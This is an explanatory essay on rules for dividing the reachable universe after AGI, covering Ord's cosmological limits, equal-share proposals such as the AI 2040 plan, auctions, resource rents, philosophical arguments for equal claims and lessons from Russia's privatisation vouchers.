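# Who Should Own the Reachable Universe? Rules for Dividing Cosmic Resources After AGI

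## What there is to divide and what a rule must settle

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Almost all of it lies outside the solar system, and nobody owns it. People have begun to ask who should own it because advanced AI might design and build craft that can travel between stars, and eventually between galaxies, much sooner than human engineers would. That AI could be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, or superintelligence, which is far more capable than the best humans at almost every task.

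*Space governance*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes one way space settlement might happen. Small, fast probes would land, build settlements out of local material and make copies of themselves, and the copies would fly on. All the launches could happen within a short period. Whoever controlled the launches might decide what happens to most of the places anyone will ever settle, and later generations could find that decision very hard to reverse.

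An entitlement rule divides the endowment by specifying who has a claim to which resources, on what grounds, from what date and with what powers. Proposed rules range from an equal share for every living person to ownership by whoever arrives first.

### How much there is

The endowment has a limit because space is expanding and the expansion is speeding up. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated this limit in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). Gravity holds neighbouring galaxies together in groups, but the gaps between groups widen. As a beam of light leaving Earth today crosses those gaps, it covers less distance each year on a map of the galaxies' current positions, and it will never get past a certain point on that map.

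Given unlimited time, light that set out at the Big Bang could cover 62.9 billion light years, measured in today's distances. It has covered 46.4 billion in the 13.8 billion years since, which leaves 16.5 billion for anything that departs now. Ord calls the sphere of that radius the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. That is less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe. Nothing we send will ever reach the rest, although their light can reach us.

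The usable amount is probably much smaller. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so ships that average a tenth of the speed of light would reach only a thousandth of the matter, or roughly 20 million galaxies. About 98% of all matter is either dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and nobody knows how to make much use of either. Other civilisations may have reached some of the matter first. The limit also depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. If it did not, the number of reachable galaxies would have no fixed ceiling, and Ord says the question is not settled.

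Even a long delay would lose little of the reachable universe. About three galaxies a year slip out of reach, or one part in 5 billion, so a century spent arguing over the fairest rule would lose about 300 galaxies out of 20 billion. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the total, and waiting a hundred million years about 2%. The loss becomes serious only at a billion years, when it reaches around 20%. After some 150 billion years, a civilisation that had stayed at home would have only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, the cluster to which the Milky Way belongs. Any reason to hurry the division comes from rivalry between people rather than from physics.

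### Near and far

Nearby and distant galaxies count the same in Ord's total, but few holders would value them equally. The solar system is available within years, whereas even at the speed of light it would take 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies and 100 billion years to reach 99% of them.

The solar system is a tiny part of the reachable universe, but its resources are vast by human standards. The Sun puts out about two billion times as much power as the Earth receives from it. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could claim the solar system's unowned resources, outgrow all its rivals and make its lead permanent without attacking anyone.

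Impatience widens the gap in value between near and distant resources. Suppose a holder discounts the future by 0.1% a year, a low rate by banking standards. A star that begins to yield something in 1,000 years is worth about 37% of what it would be worth if it did so today, and one that begins in 10,000 years is worth less than 0.005%. The Virgo cluster, 50 million light years away, is worth practically nothing. A holder with no discount rate would consider only how much each place eventually yields, and would give up one nearby star for a few distant galaxies. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists this difference in patience among the reasons why groups with different values could still benefit from trade. The difference also makes "an equal share" ambiguous unless a rule specifies whether shares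 must be equal in matter, in distance or in value to the holder.

### Why divide at all

The alternative to division would be to agree on the best use of everything and then carry it out. That plan depends on everyone's idealized values turning out alike, meaning what each person or group would want after full information and long, careful reflection. Forethought doubts they would. Small differences in values could grow with reflection, just as people who set off from one spot in slightly different directions end up far apart after a long walk, and humanity has done very little of this reflection so far. Nearly everybody now agrees that health and wealth are good, but these help with almost any aim, and the agreement may end once people are rich enough to pursue the aims themselves. Even two convinced utilitarians would have to settle which experiences are best and what sort of brain or computer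 produces them most efficiently, and shared human nature seems too unspecific to pick out one answer. If values did diverge, a single plan would override somebody's, across billions of galaxies and perhaps for good. Forethought also takes seriously the possibility that some moral truths would lead all careful thinkers to the same views. In that case division would do little harm, since holders who agree can pool what they have. Extortion is a worse problem for division. One holder could threaten to create things that another finds abhorrent unless the other gives in to its demands, and carrying out even a few such threats might spoil much of the good.

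### Linear and satiable preferences

How much a person minds a small share depends on how much they value having more. Someone with linear preferences values each added unit equally, so half the resources are half as good as all of them. Someone with satiable preferences needs only a small amount to be nearly satisfied.

Suppose 1,000 galaxies are to be divided between two holders, one linear and one satiable. With *x* galaxies, the linear holder's satisfaction is *x*/1,000, and the satiable holder's is *x*/(*x* + 1), which rises steeply at first and then hardly at all.

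| Galaxies to the satiable holder | Galaxies to the linear holder | Satiable holder's satisfaction | Linear holder's satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 500 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 99 | 901 | 99% | 90.1% |
| 9 | 991 | 90% | 99.1% |

When the split moves from even to 99 and 901, the satiable holder loses less than one percentage point and the linear holder gains forty. Forethought's illustration has the same structure. People with ordinary ideas of a good life turn the Milky Way into their utopia, utilitarians take every other galaxy, and each side gets nearly everything it wanted. Two linear holders can make such a bargain only if they want different kinds of places or can find a use of the same resources that pleases both. Otherwise, one loses every galaxy the other gains.

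The two types also choose differently between nine galaxies for certain and an even chance of all 1,000. The satiable holder takes the nine, which give it 90% of the possible value, compared with an average of about 50% from the gamble. The linear holder gambles, because nine galaxies give it only 0.9%. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) argues that agents with different values may do better, on average, by compromising than by fighting for everything. This argument applies easily to satiable holders, but a linear holder who expects to win has reason to compromise only if it is offered a large share or the fight would be damaging enough.

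Even a tiny fraction of the endowment is enormous. The essay *If the stars were given out today* divides 2 × 10²¹ stars in proportion to present wealth, or about 4.4 million stars per dollar. People who own less than $10,000 would each get, on average, 3% as many stars as there are in the Milky Way. The author finds it hard to imagine any appetite that this wouldn't satisfy. But the result depends on reaching other galaxies. If only the Milky Way were available, a person would need about $4,500 of wealth to get a whole star, and the average person in the poorest group would get a sixth of one.

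There is also a good argument that people could want vast resources for themselves. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that usable energy can ultimately be turned into years of life, which don't lose their appeal the way extra rooms in a mansion do. On that view, someone with one galaxy lives roughly a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand. Even the shorter life would be unimaginably long, but a person would still want each additional galaxy about as much as the last, even without altruistic motives.

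Forethought expects linear wants to matter more as people grow richer, because satiable wants are met first and further wealth goes to the rest. Those remaining wants may not be generous. Someone might want to collect galaxies, or to own more of them than a rival. As some evidence of this, Forethought estimates that billionaires give away around 6% of the income their fortunes could yield. A rule therefore shouldn't assume that most people will always be easy to satisfy.

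### What a rule must settle

Every entitlement rule must specify a holder, the unit that owns a share. The holder could be an individual, a state, or a value community, which is a group defined by shared values instead of territory or citizenship. This choice determines whose wishes count. If a state holds the share, citizens who disagree with their government may see none of their own values carried out. If individuals hold it, the rule must define what counts as one individual. A reader of the LessWrong post objected that people would clone themselves to collect more shares, and its author replied that a person and their clones could count as one holder.

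A rule must also settle what entitles someone to a share. It might be being alive, getting there first, or having helped to build or pay for the AI that made the journey possible. These criteria would give shares to very different people. They also reward different behaviour, since anyone who knows the criterion in advance can race to meet it.

A rule that divides resources among people must also settle when to count them. A snapshot share goes only to those alive, or enrolled, on one fixed day, and everyone who comes into existence afterwards (the afterborn) depends on gifts, inheritance or a second rule. The LessWrong post suggests dividing the resources in stages instead. The first 1,000 light years would go to holders now, and some later contest or civic process would assign each further shell of the same thickness. Another version releases 10% of the resources now, 10% in a century,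 10% in a millennium and so on. Staged release lets people repair mistakes between rounds, and it seems a sensible precaution because little is lost by waiting. But the author concedes that winners of the early rounds could use their holdings to improve themselves and win the later ones.

A rule also has to say what holders may do with a share. Holders may sell tradable claims, but they may not sell, pledge or lease away inalienable ones, and the post would ban even a thousand-year lease. Allowing sales lets impatient holders trade distant galaxies for something they can enjoy now, but it also lets a few people accumulate ownership at prices set when hardly anyone knows what a galaxy is worth. Inheritance rules matter for similar reasons. If shares pass only from parent to child, a single initial allocation can determine which families own the galaxies a million years later.

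Finally, somebody has to make the decision, and judging by history, it may be whoever moves first. *Carving Up the Future*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, notes that within 15 months of Columbus's return from the Americas in March 1493, Spain and Portugal had negotiated a treaty dividing the lands between them, even though they had no maps. States are already making claims in space. On the night of the US elections in November 2026, President Trump issued a proclamation asserting an American right to develop and settle the solar system under US law (Dinner, *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*, 2026).

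A rule for dividing the universe must also settle how it will be enforced, and distance makes enforcement hard. By Ord's figures, a craft can travel at most 8.2 billion light years and still return or send a message home. Seven eighths of the reachable volume lies beyond that distance, and no one there could ever report a theft to Earth. Closer in, enforcement would be possible but slow. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* imagines a trader who keeps a bargain for two million years before the other side's cheating comes to light. The essay proposes sending an enforcer with each probe. The people who write the first probes' instructions would then set property law everywhere the probes go.

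### Two tests

A rule passes the fairness test if those who get least under it could reasonably accept it. Anyone can wish for more, but a refusal is reasonable when some other rule would spare the worst-off their loss without imposing an equal or greater loss on someone else. People can object to the basis for the division as well as the size of their share. Under a division by present wealth, a poor person with satiable wants might have three billion stars and no use for more, but could still object that shares depended only on who happened to be rich in the decade AGI arrived. If that person's wants were linear, they could object to the amount as well.

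A rule passes the feasibility test if those able to block it would accept it. The treaty between Spain and Portugal did well on this test because it suited the two crowns that could have wrecked it, though it would fail any fairness test that counted the people already living in the Americas. For the cosmic endowment, very few actors could be in a position to block a rule. Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI 2040*, a scenario and policy plan for the arrival of superintelligence, that if the present race continues and the companies manage to align their AIs, a tiny group or even one person could control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Access to orbit may be almost as concentrated. In Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), the speakers discuss how SpaceX could give the United States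 around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could use that lead to lock rivals out of space.

The terms that blockers will accept depend on what they could get without a deal and on whether the rule covers near or far resources. 80,000 Hours suggests that governments may be unusually flexible about far resources. A nation is less likely than humanity to survive into the distant future, so it should discount distant gains more steeply, and making concessions over other galaxies would show goodwill while giving up little. By the same reasoning, governments would probably fight much harder over the asteroids.

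## Equal claims for every living person: the AI 2040 plan

The simplest way to divide the endowment is to give everyone alive the same amount. *AI 2040* ends with a version of this idea. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China hold superintelligence back until 2040, and when it arrives, the AIs work with human governments to plan the settlement of other stars. The division appears only in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. The team worried that a discussion of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario.

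### What each person would receive

As readers describe it, the plan gives everyone tickets, which are claims to some part of space, and uses an auction to help decide who gets which galaxies. Holders may sell their claims, perhaps after a waiting period. A tenth of the resources goes to people who behaved altruistically. Every holder must respect certain universal rights, including freedom from slavery and torture.

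The epilogue describes a particular division to help readers picture a possible solution, and its terms aren't meant to be final. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors wrote that people should mostly hand such questions to the AIs by then.

The size of an equal share depends on how far people can travel. The table divides various totals among 8.3 billion people, before anything is set aside for altruists.

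| What people can use | Total | Equal share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything within reach at the speed of light | 20 billion galaxies | 2.4 galaxies |
| Everything within reach at a tenth of that speed | 20 million galaxies | 1/415 of a galaxy |
| The Milky Way | 100 to 400 billion stars | 12 to 48 stars |
| The Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts | 4.6 × 10¹⁶ watts |

The essay *Carving Up the Future* advises readers not to settle for less than three galaxies, which is more than an equal division could provide. After a tenth goes to the altruists, the basic share falls to 2.2 galaxies, or one part in 9.2 billion. This is close to the rough figure of one ten-billionth used by one reader of the plan.

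The Sun, in the last row of the table, is the most immediate case. People could divide it by dividing its light. Each person's equal share of a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance would cover about 34 million square kilometres, somewhat more than the area of Africa, and the sunlight crossing it would carry over 2,000 times as much power as all of humanity uses today. That share would be worthless without material to build collectors, so an equal division of the Sun would have to include the planets and asteroids too.

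The number of claimants could also grow. The AI Futures Project wants to reward AIs that cooperate with people but hasn't settled what form the reward should take. If the reward were galaxies, every human share would shrink.

### The altruists' tenth

A tenth of the endowment is two billion galaxies. If a million people were officially recognized as altruists and split it equally, each would get 2,000 galaxies on top of a basic share of about two. If 830 million were recognized, each would get an extra 2.4, roughly doubling their holdings.

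The LessWrong post *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* criticises this part of the plan. It predicts that people who fear permanent inequality will try to get rich rather than be good in the hope of a prize. It also argues that the scheme would be unusually easy to game. If people can earn galaxies by scoring well on a measure of altruism, they have a reason to raise their scores whether or not they help anyone. The fewer people who receive the prize, the more each gets, which strengthens the incentive to pretend.

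Judges could avoid the problem by counting only what people did before they knew about the prize, but then the prize couldn't encourage anyone to behave better. Reliable lie detectors might help. In *AI 2040*, AIs invent them in the late 2030s, and one of the authors puts the chance of this at about two in three in the world they describe, rising to 95% with superintelligence. A lie detector could show whether someone gave money away to win galaxies, but not whether a nurse, a vaccine researcher or a generous billionaire had been the most altruistic. With 2,000 galaxies at stake, people would fight over the definition of altruism.

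### Turning a number into galaxies

Two people with 2.4 galaxies each may have holdings of very different value, because a dwarf galaxy can have a few million stars and a giant one more than a trillion. Distance also affects value. Settlers can send a message home only from the nearest eighth of the reachable volume, which has fewer than one galaxy for every three people.

A lottery would give everyone the same chance of getting a good galaxy, but the resulting holdings would be unequal and might last for billions of years. When the state of Georgia used lotteries between 1805 and 1833 to give away land it had taken from the Creek and the Cherokee, some winners got rich soil, some got poor soil, and many entrants got nothing. A person who drew two galaxies at random would have a 77% chance of getting two that were out of range of two-way contact with Earth. The organisers could reduce the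 inequality by sorting galaxies by size and distance and letting everyone draw from each group. But the draw still wouldn't take people's preferences into account, so a nearby galaxy would be as likely to go to someone happy to wait ten billion years as to someone unwilling to wait a century.

An auction with equal budgets accounts for those differences. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described one in *What Is Equality? Part 2* (1981). Shipwrecked people on an uninhabited island each receive the same number of clamshells and bid for everything the island contains. The bidding continues until nobody would rather have someone else's bundle than their own.

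Suppose there are ten galaxies, one near and nine far, and two bidders with 100 tokens each. The patient bidder values all ten equally. The impatient one values the near galaxy as much as 100 far ones. If the near galaxy costs 100 tokens and each far one costs about 11, the impatient bidder buys the near one and the patient bidder buys the other nine. The impatient bidder gets 92% of the total value it places on the ten galaxies, and the patient one gets 90%. If they had split every galaxy in half, each would have had 50%. Neither has reason to envy the other, since both bundles cost 100 tokens and either bidder could have bought the other's.

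This gain comes entirely from the difference in tastes. Two impatient bidders would push up the price of the near galaxy until each could afford only half of it, leaving them no better off than with an even split. If the galaxy had to go to one owner, no price would work, because both would want it at 100 tokens and neither could afford it at 101. The Wharton business school, which has used such a market to assign course places since 2013, handles these ties by giving students slightly different budgets. A galaxy is also easier to divide than a course place, because it has billions of stars.

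Everyone has to bid with an equal budget of tokens. In a dollar auction, one person with $1 billion could match the combined bids of 10,000 people with $100,000 each, so resources would be divided according to present wealth. Bidders also need to know what they are buying. Someone whose AI adviser understood how to use a dim red star could get a bargain at the expense of everyone whose adviser didn't. *AI 2040* reduces this danger by making the same AIs available to people all over the world.

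People could also leave the galaxies undivided and share the income from them. The economist Henry George proposed something similar for land in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). He wanted the state to tax away the full rental value of land while leaving buildings and labour untaxed. In space, settlers would keep whatever they built around a star but pay an annual tax equal to the highest bid to rent the star without those improvements. Everybody would receive an equal share of the proceeds, including people with no interest in space. The tax would be higher for stars close to Earth, which would attract higher bids than distant ones. It would not reduce the supply of stars, since nobody produces them.

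Alaska shares some of its oil wealth this way. Since 1982, the state has paid every eligible resident an equal yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. *AI 2040* includes a similar payment on Earth. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan ties a "citizen's dividend" to the growth of computing power, so it rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

Distance would limit a galactic dividend. Rent from the Virgo cluster would take at least 50 million years to arrive, and most of the reachable galaxies could never send any. Forethought suggests that the AI enforcer on each probe might collect taxes and spend them on public goods. That could work within a star system, but it would not get a dividend to people on Earth. Settlers bound for far galaxies would have to pay before they left, using what they owned nearby, which amounts to an auction. It therefore makes sense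 to share rent from the Sun and the nearest stars, where income can flow back, and to auction everything else to bidders with equal budgets.

### Nobody made the stars

A carpenter who makes a chair from her own wood has a claim to it that other people lack. Nobody has such a claim to a galaxy, because nobody made one or bought one from its maker. It seems to follow that no one should start with a larger share than anyone else.

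One objection to this argument is that if nobody has a special claim to the stars, perhaps nobody has any claim, and they belong to whoever gets there first. Left-libertarians hold that people own themselves but have equal claims to the natural world, and two philosophers in this tradition have tried to answer the objection.

In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), Hillel Steiner starts from an equal right to freedom. Every action needs some physical space and material, so a person who controls neither isn't free to do anything. Rights also have to be consistent. If two people each have the right to decide what happens to the same field at the same time, one must give way, and that person never really had the right. Steiner concludes that rights must divide the world into separate domains, and that equal freedom requires equal starting portions of whatever nobody made. Anyone who takes more owes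 compensation to those left with less. Steiner would have the owners of natural resources pay the resources' rental value into a global fund, from which everyone would draw equally.

In *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), Michael Otsuka considers the view that people may take whatever unowned things they like as long as they leave nobody worse off than before. This allows the first arrival to keep practically the whole benefit. If a company claimed all 20 billion galaxies tomorrow, most people would be no worse off, since they had no way of reaching even one. Otsuka asks why the company should have the entire gain when it did nothing to create the galaxies and others could have used them too. Otsuka defends a stricter condition, that people may take unowned resources only if they leave enough for everyone else to take an equally good share.

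Both arguments depend on treating people as equals before anyone has taken anything, so they won't persuade someone who rejects that premise. But the usual grounds for ownership, such as long occupation or labour, don't yet apply to a galaxy that no human has visited, and it is hard to see what other premise would.

Equal division has very different consequences from another old idea, that humanity owns the world in common. Mathias Risse defends common ownership of the Earth in *On Global Justice* (2012). On his account, co-ownership entitles each person to an equal opportunity to meet their basic needs, as far as this depends on resources that belong to all, rather than to one part in 8.3 billion of everything. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century jurist whose work Risse revives, borrowed Cicero's comparison with a theatre. The theatre is open to the public, and a seat belongs to whoever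 has taken it until the performance ends, without anyone working out each spectator's share of the building.

Suppose one company took every star but the Sun, plus 99.9% of the Sun's output, and left 0.1% to everyone else. Each person would still have more than twice the power that all of humanity uses today, which could easily cover basic needs. They would have little ground for complaint under common ownership in Risse's sense, but under equal division they would have lost almost everything that was theirs. Risse was writing about the Earth and recognises other sources of justice besides common ownership, so this conclusion about galaxies is not Risse's own. But the example shows that a promise to treat space as "the common property of humanity" could let very few people control nearly all of it.

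There is also a practical argument for equal shares. According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, the supplement warns that people who expect bargaining power to decide the division will compete for position during the years when AI is improving fastest, when they ought to be cooperating to reduce the risks. Fixing equal shares in advance would make it less profitable to be ahead. The post replies that being ahead would become profitable again if the rich could buy up everyone else's claims.

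### Equal resources, unequal lives

The same resources can do more for one person than for another. Someone with a severe disability, for example, might need far more than someone without one to live equally well. Otsuka accepts this and considers shares equally good when they give people the same opportunity for welfare, judged by something very close to their idealized values.

Otsuka illustrates the idea with an island where some people can farm and others are too disabled to work. If the disabled islanders own the whole shoreline and the farmers own the farmland inland, the farmers will trade food for access to the beach. Everyone can live well, and nobody has to force the farmers to help.

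Ordinary differences in need hardly matter when each person has 2.4 galaxies, because any medicine, equipment or care they required would use a tiny fraction of that. The objection still applies to people with linear preferences whose ideals take a lot of resources to fulfil. If one person wants to create as many happy beings as possible, and another wants to create beings that each take 1,000 times as much energy, a planner would have to give the second person 99.9% of the resources for them to create equal numbers. Everyone would then have a reason to adopt resource-intensive ideals, or claim to have them. Dworkin thought that people should be compensated for their handicaps but not for their ambitions, and that seems the better rule here. It also means that the people dividing the galaxies don't have to measure and compare what everyone on Earth finds worthwhile.

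### Holders with harmful aims

Equal shares would go to cruel and fanatical people as well as kind ones. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics. The reader included the world's Muslims in the count, which is a poor way to count fanatics, but the objection doesn't depend on that count. If only one person in a million wanted to fill their share with misery, those 8,300 people would together own about 20,000 galaxies.

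Another participant defended the plan by comparing it to religious toleration. People used to fight wars over which faith should prevail, and agreeing to tolerate each other has turned out better than most other deals they have tried. Without such an agreement, groups would compete to impose their values on the entire future, and the best values might not win. The participant expected dogmatic settlers to change anyway, since a sect would be unlikely to keep exactly the same beliefs for more than a few thousand years.

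That prediction may underestimate what AI can do. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI and philosophy, asked what would stop people from telling their AIs to keep them faithful to a creed. The plan's defender thought that few people would both think strategically about AI and want to freeze their beliefs. But believers don't need to think strategically. Once an AI can do this competently, somebody among the billions of religious believers will ask it to, and others will copy them to prove their loyalty. The critics have the stronger case on this point. The defender did suggest a remedy, a rule that people can't make permanent commitments without some understanding of what they are giving up.

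Toleration also does nothing for the people inside a tyrant's territory. The reader who raised the objection pointed to the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, which was terrible for Afghan women. This is why the universal rights matter so much to the plan. The plan's defender thought a right to leave might be added. That would help too, but it would do little for people who have never learned that there is anywhere else to go.

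The bans on slavery and torture are hard to define for minds unlike ours. The supplement accepts that a superintelligence may need to think hard to work out exactly where the limits lie. The questions it raises include what counts as a negative experience, and whether a painful one is permissible if it is necessary for a very good life. One commenter wondered why AIs wise enough to answer such questions shouldn't also work out what an ideal civilisation would be like, before anybody negotiated a treaty. An author of the plan largely agreed, but conceded that making AIs this good at philosophy could be very difficult, and wished that the team had thought about it more carefully.

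Someone would also have to enforce the rights. Forethought fears that a star system may be easy to defend and hard to invade, so neighbours might be unable to stop cruelty even if they knew about it. They might not know, because a computer running miserable minds could look the same from a distance as one running happy minds. The supplement proposes an AI enforcer for each probe to stop settlers from seizing other people's stars. Forethought would extend the enforcer's duties to preventing vast suffering and the destruction of the universe, which would require it to inspect how settlers used their computers and to remain stronger than everyone else in the system.

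Forethought warns that the enforcers could lock in a bad code, and that if they were all identical, a single flaw could affect every settlement at once. The essay suggests building them to different designs, but more designs raise the chance that one of them fails. Forethought would probably oppose the whole arrangement without strong guarantees that the enforcers would stick to a narrow set of rules. It would let all the settlers amend the code by vote, but ballots from the farthest settlements could never reach Earth. The universal rights would therefore need to be very nearly correct before the first probes left.

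Equal shares therefore limit harm only if the rights work. Without working rights, some atrocities are close to certain, because among so many holders a few will probably be cruel. Giving everything to one ruler would avoid that near-certainty but risk something much worse, a cruel ruler with no neighbours who have better values.

### Holders who want little

Many people might have no use for two galaxies. If nine out of ten holders had satiable preferences that a single star could meet, almost 18 billion galaxies would go to people who gained practically nothing from them. Someone who wanted to create as many good lives as possible could do far more with those galaxies, so leaving them idle would be an enormous loss.

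*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* suggests that nearly everyone would probably find some use for their share rather than leave it idle, even if only to mine it and send the output home. That might be true of nearby stars, but it can't be true of most galaxies.

A better answer is that a claim can be worth having even if its owner doesn't want to use it. Someone content with one star could give the rest of their share to a charity, a church or a grandchild, and an equal share lets them make that choice themselves. Otherwise, somebody would have to judge whose use is best. That would require an agreement about values that people don't have, and everyone would have a reason to exaggerate how much they want. Equal budgets also help, because people who care about only one nearby star can spend all their tokens on it and leave the distant galaxies to bidders who want them.

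Some holders would also sell their tickets, though perhaps not many. The reader who objected to fanatics doubted that all the money on Earth could persuade more than a small minority to sell, since even people with only a mild interest in space would care a little about what happened in their part of it. The reader supposed that some would keep their galaxies because they wanted to be worshipped by new forms of life.

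## May people sell their share? Russia's privatisation vouchers

An equal division can become very unequal once people start to trade. Someone who sells their two galaxies for a house has no galaxies left to pass on, while the buyer's heirs may keep them for billions of years. Russia is the usual cautionary example. In 1992 it gave almost every citizen a voucher, an equal claim on state property. About a decade later a few businessmen controlled much of the country's industry, though the vouchers were only part of the reason.

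### An equal claim on Russian industry

The government began handing out vouchers in October 1992. It offered 148 million of them, one per citizen, according to The Moscow Times' *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization*. Supyan writes in the journal *Demokratizatsiya* that supporters of free distribution argued that the Russian people had helped to create the country's wealth over the previous decades and so had a right to share in it. This argument doesn't apply to galaxies, which nobody helped to create, but dividing them equally would follow the same rule of an equal share for everyone.

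Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 roubles, then about $25. The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians* reports that some 144 million people received one and had until mid-1994 to use it. They could buy shares in their employer, bid for shares in other companies at public auctions, or exchange the voucher for shares in an investment fund.

Russians could also sell their vouchers. Most other countries with voucher schemes, including Czechoslovakia, Lithuania and Mongolia, banned trading. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, economists who had advised the Russian government, discuss such bans in *Voucher privatization* (1994). A ban might stop rich buyers from taking advantage of poor sellers who didn't know what their vouchers were worth. But the economists thought a ban would hurt the poor more, because people who needed money would sell anyway, at very bad prices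 on a black market. Open trading also let an investor collect enough vouchers to buy a large stake in one company and challenge its managers.

Most bidders at the auctions put in their vouchers without naming a price and split the shares on offer. If a company offered 1,000 shares and received 40 vouchers, each voucher bought 25 shares. If it received 4,000, each bought a quarter of a share. Bidders could set a maximum price, but fewer than 2% did, and even large investors seem to have had little idea what the companies were worth.

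The vouchers soon traded far below their face value. Clarke (1992), in *Yeltsin's 'people's capitalism' scheme aids mafia*, gives a price from the first weeks, and The Moscow Times' *The Voucher a Compromise That Worked* gives two from the last months. Consumer prices rose more than tenfold in between, so the approximate dollar values give a better comparison.

| Date | Roubles per voucher | Dollars per voucher |
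| --- | --- | --- |
| October 1992 (face value) | 10,000 | 25 |
| Early November 1992 | 4,000 | 10 |
| 25 March 1994 | 50,000 | 29 |
| 1 June 1994 | 20,000 | 10 |

Some people got much less. Clarke describes a handwritten notice outside a Moscow bread shop offering 1,000 roubles for a voucher when the exchanges were paying just over 4,000. Passers-by had torn off all the tags with the buyer's phone number.

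### Who ended up with the companies

Only 30% of Russians sold their vouchers for cash, according to The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out on Voucher Privatization*, and about 46% invested them as the government had intended. The case for banning sales is therefore less simple than it would be if most Russians had sold to a few rich buyers.

Many of the investors did badly too. Some gave their vouchers to unlicensed funds whose directors disappeared with the money. Even the established funds got few shares for their vouchers. *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation* reports that about 500 active funds collected 23.2% of all the vouchers but obtained only 5.7% of the ownership of the privatised companies. The funds had to bid at open auctions, while managers and workers could buy shares in their own companies much more cheaply at closed auctions.

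These insiders were the main winners of the voucher years. At most companies, the staff chose a scheme that let them buy 51% of the voting shares at a price based on old book values, which high inflation had made almost meaningless. *Kremlin Capitalism* (Blasi, Kroumova and Kruse, 1997) found that insiders still owned almost 60% of the average privatised company in 1996. Ordinary workers held most of that stake, but managers usually had control. *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms* (Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski) surveyed 148 funds with shares in about 5,000 companies and concluded that outside investors had little influence over how managers ran those companies.

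The most notorious fortunes came from a separate programme called loans for shares. In late 1995, more than a year after the vouchers expired, the government borrowed from banks and pledged its shares in large oil and metals companies as security. It didn't repay, and the lenders sold the shares, often to companies they controlled. The bank Menatep ran an auction in which a buyer tied to the bank won 45% of the oil company Yukos for $159 million. Less than two years later, the whole company was worth about $6 billion on the stock market.

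Economists and lawyers still disagree about how much each programme contributed. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000), in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*, blame both, although they had once supported rapid privatisation. In their account, the voucher programme created thousands of private companies before Russia had any reliable way to stop managers from stealing from shareholders. Loans for shares then gave the biggest companies to people who used their new wealth to corrupt the government and block reform. Daniel Treisman argues in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (2010) that loans for shares mattered less than its reputation suggests, partly because many of the stakes went to managers who already ran the companies. Guriev and Rachinsky found in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (2005) that 22 business groups controlled about two fifths of sales in the industries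 they studied.

Czechoslovakia's experience suggests that a ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented this. Czechs and Slovaks couldn't legally sell theirs, so most gave investment funds the right to bid. Boycko and colleagues note that several funds each collected more than 10% of the total. One of the largest belonged to Viktor Kožený, who promised people about ten times what they had paid for their vouchers. A Czech court later convicted him in absentia of fraud.

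A ban on sales might have protected the people who rang the number outside the bread shop, but it would not have helped those who kept their shares and watched managers strip the company. A galaxy's owner could be in a similar position to those shareholders, since almost nobody will build their own probe. Whoever builds the probes and writes their instructions will be in the managers' position, and owners will need a way to make sure the probes do what they asked.

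### Galaxies for houses

In July 2026, a critic of *AI 2040* argued on LessWrong that the plan's epilogue would repeat Russia's mistake. The epilogue distributes claims widely but lets people sell them for assets on Earth. Rich people could buy other people's galaxies, and the distribution of wealth in the decade AGI arrived would become permanent. The critic would make the claims inalienable instead.

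The law already forbids some sales, even by willing sellers. Americans can't sell their future Social Security payments, most countries ban the sale of kidneys, and nobody can sell themselves into slavery. The critic puts galaxies in the same category because their energy could determine how long a person lives.

The critic's history is slightly inaccurate, since fewer than a third of Russians sold their vouchers for cash, but the argument doesn't depend on Russia. Present wealth will shape who owns space whenever some people want galaxies, others need money, and the law allows them to trade.

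A full ban on selling shares would prevent trades that benefit both sides. In the earlier example of two people with 500 galaxies each, the satiable holder could hand over most of their share with hardly any loss, and the linear holder would benefit greatly. The ban would forbid this trade even if the satiable holder would much rather have something else than the galaxies.

People could get some of these gains without being able to buy space with their present wealth. The law could let them swap space for space but not for money, houses or company shares, just as Wharton students can bid for courses with tokens but not with money. An impatient person could still give up distant galaxies for a few more nearby stars. People would try to get round the rule with secret side payments, but buying a million galaxies this way would be harder to hide than buying one.

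### What would a galaxy cost?

The AI researcher Thomas Kwa has roughly estimated the price of a galaxy. All the world's assets were worth about $500 trillion in early 2026. If the 20 billion reachable galaxies were together worth as much, each would cost $25,000, or $13,000 if we count only the $260 trillion that people could readily invest.

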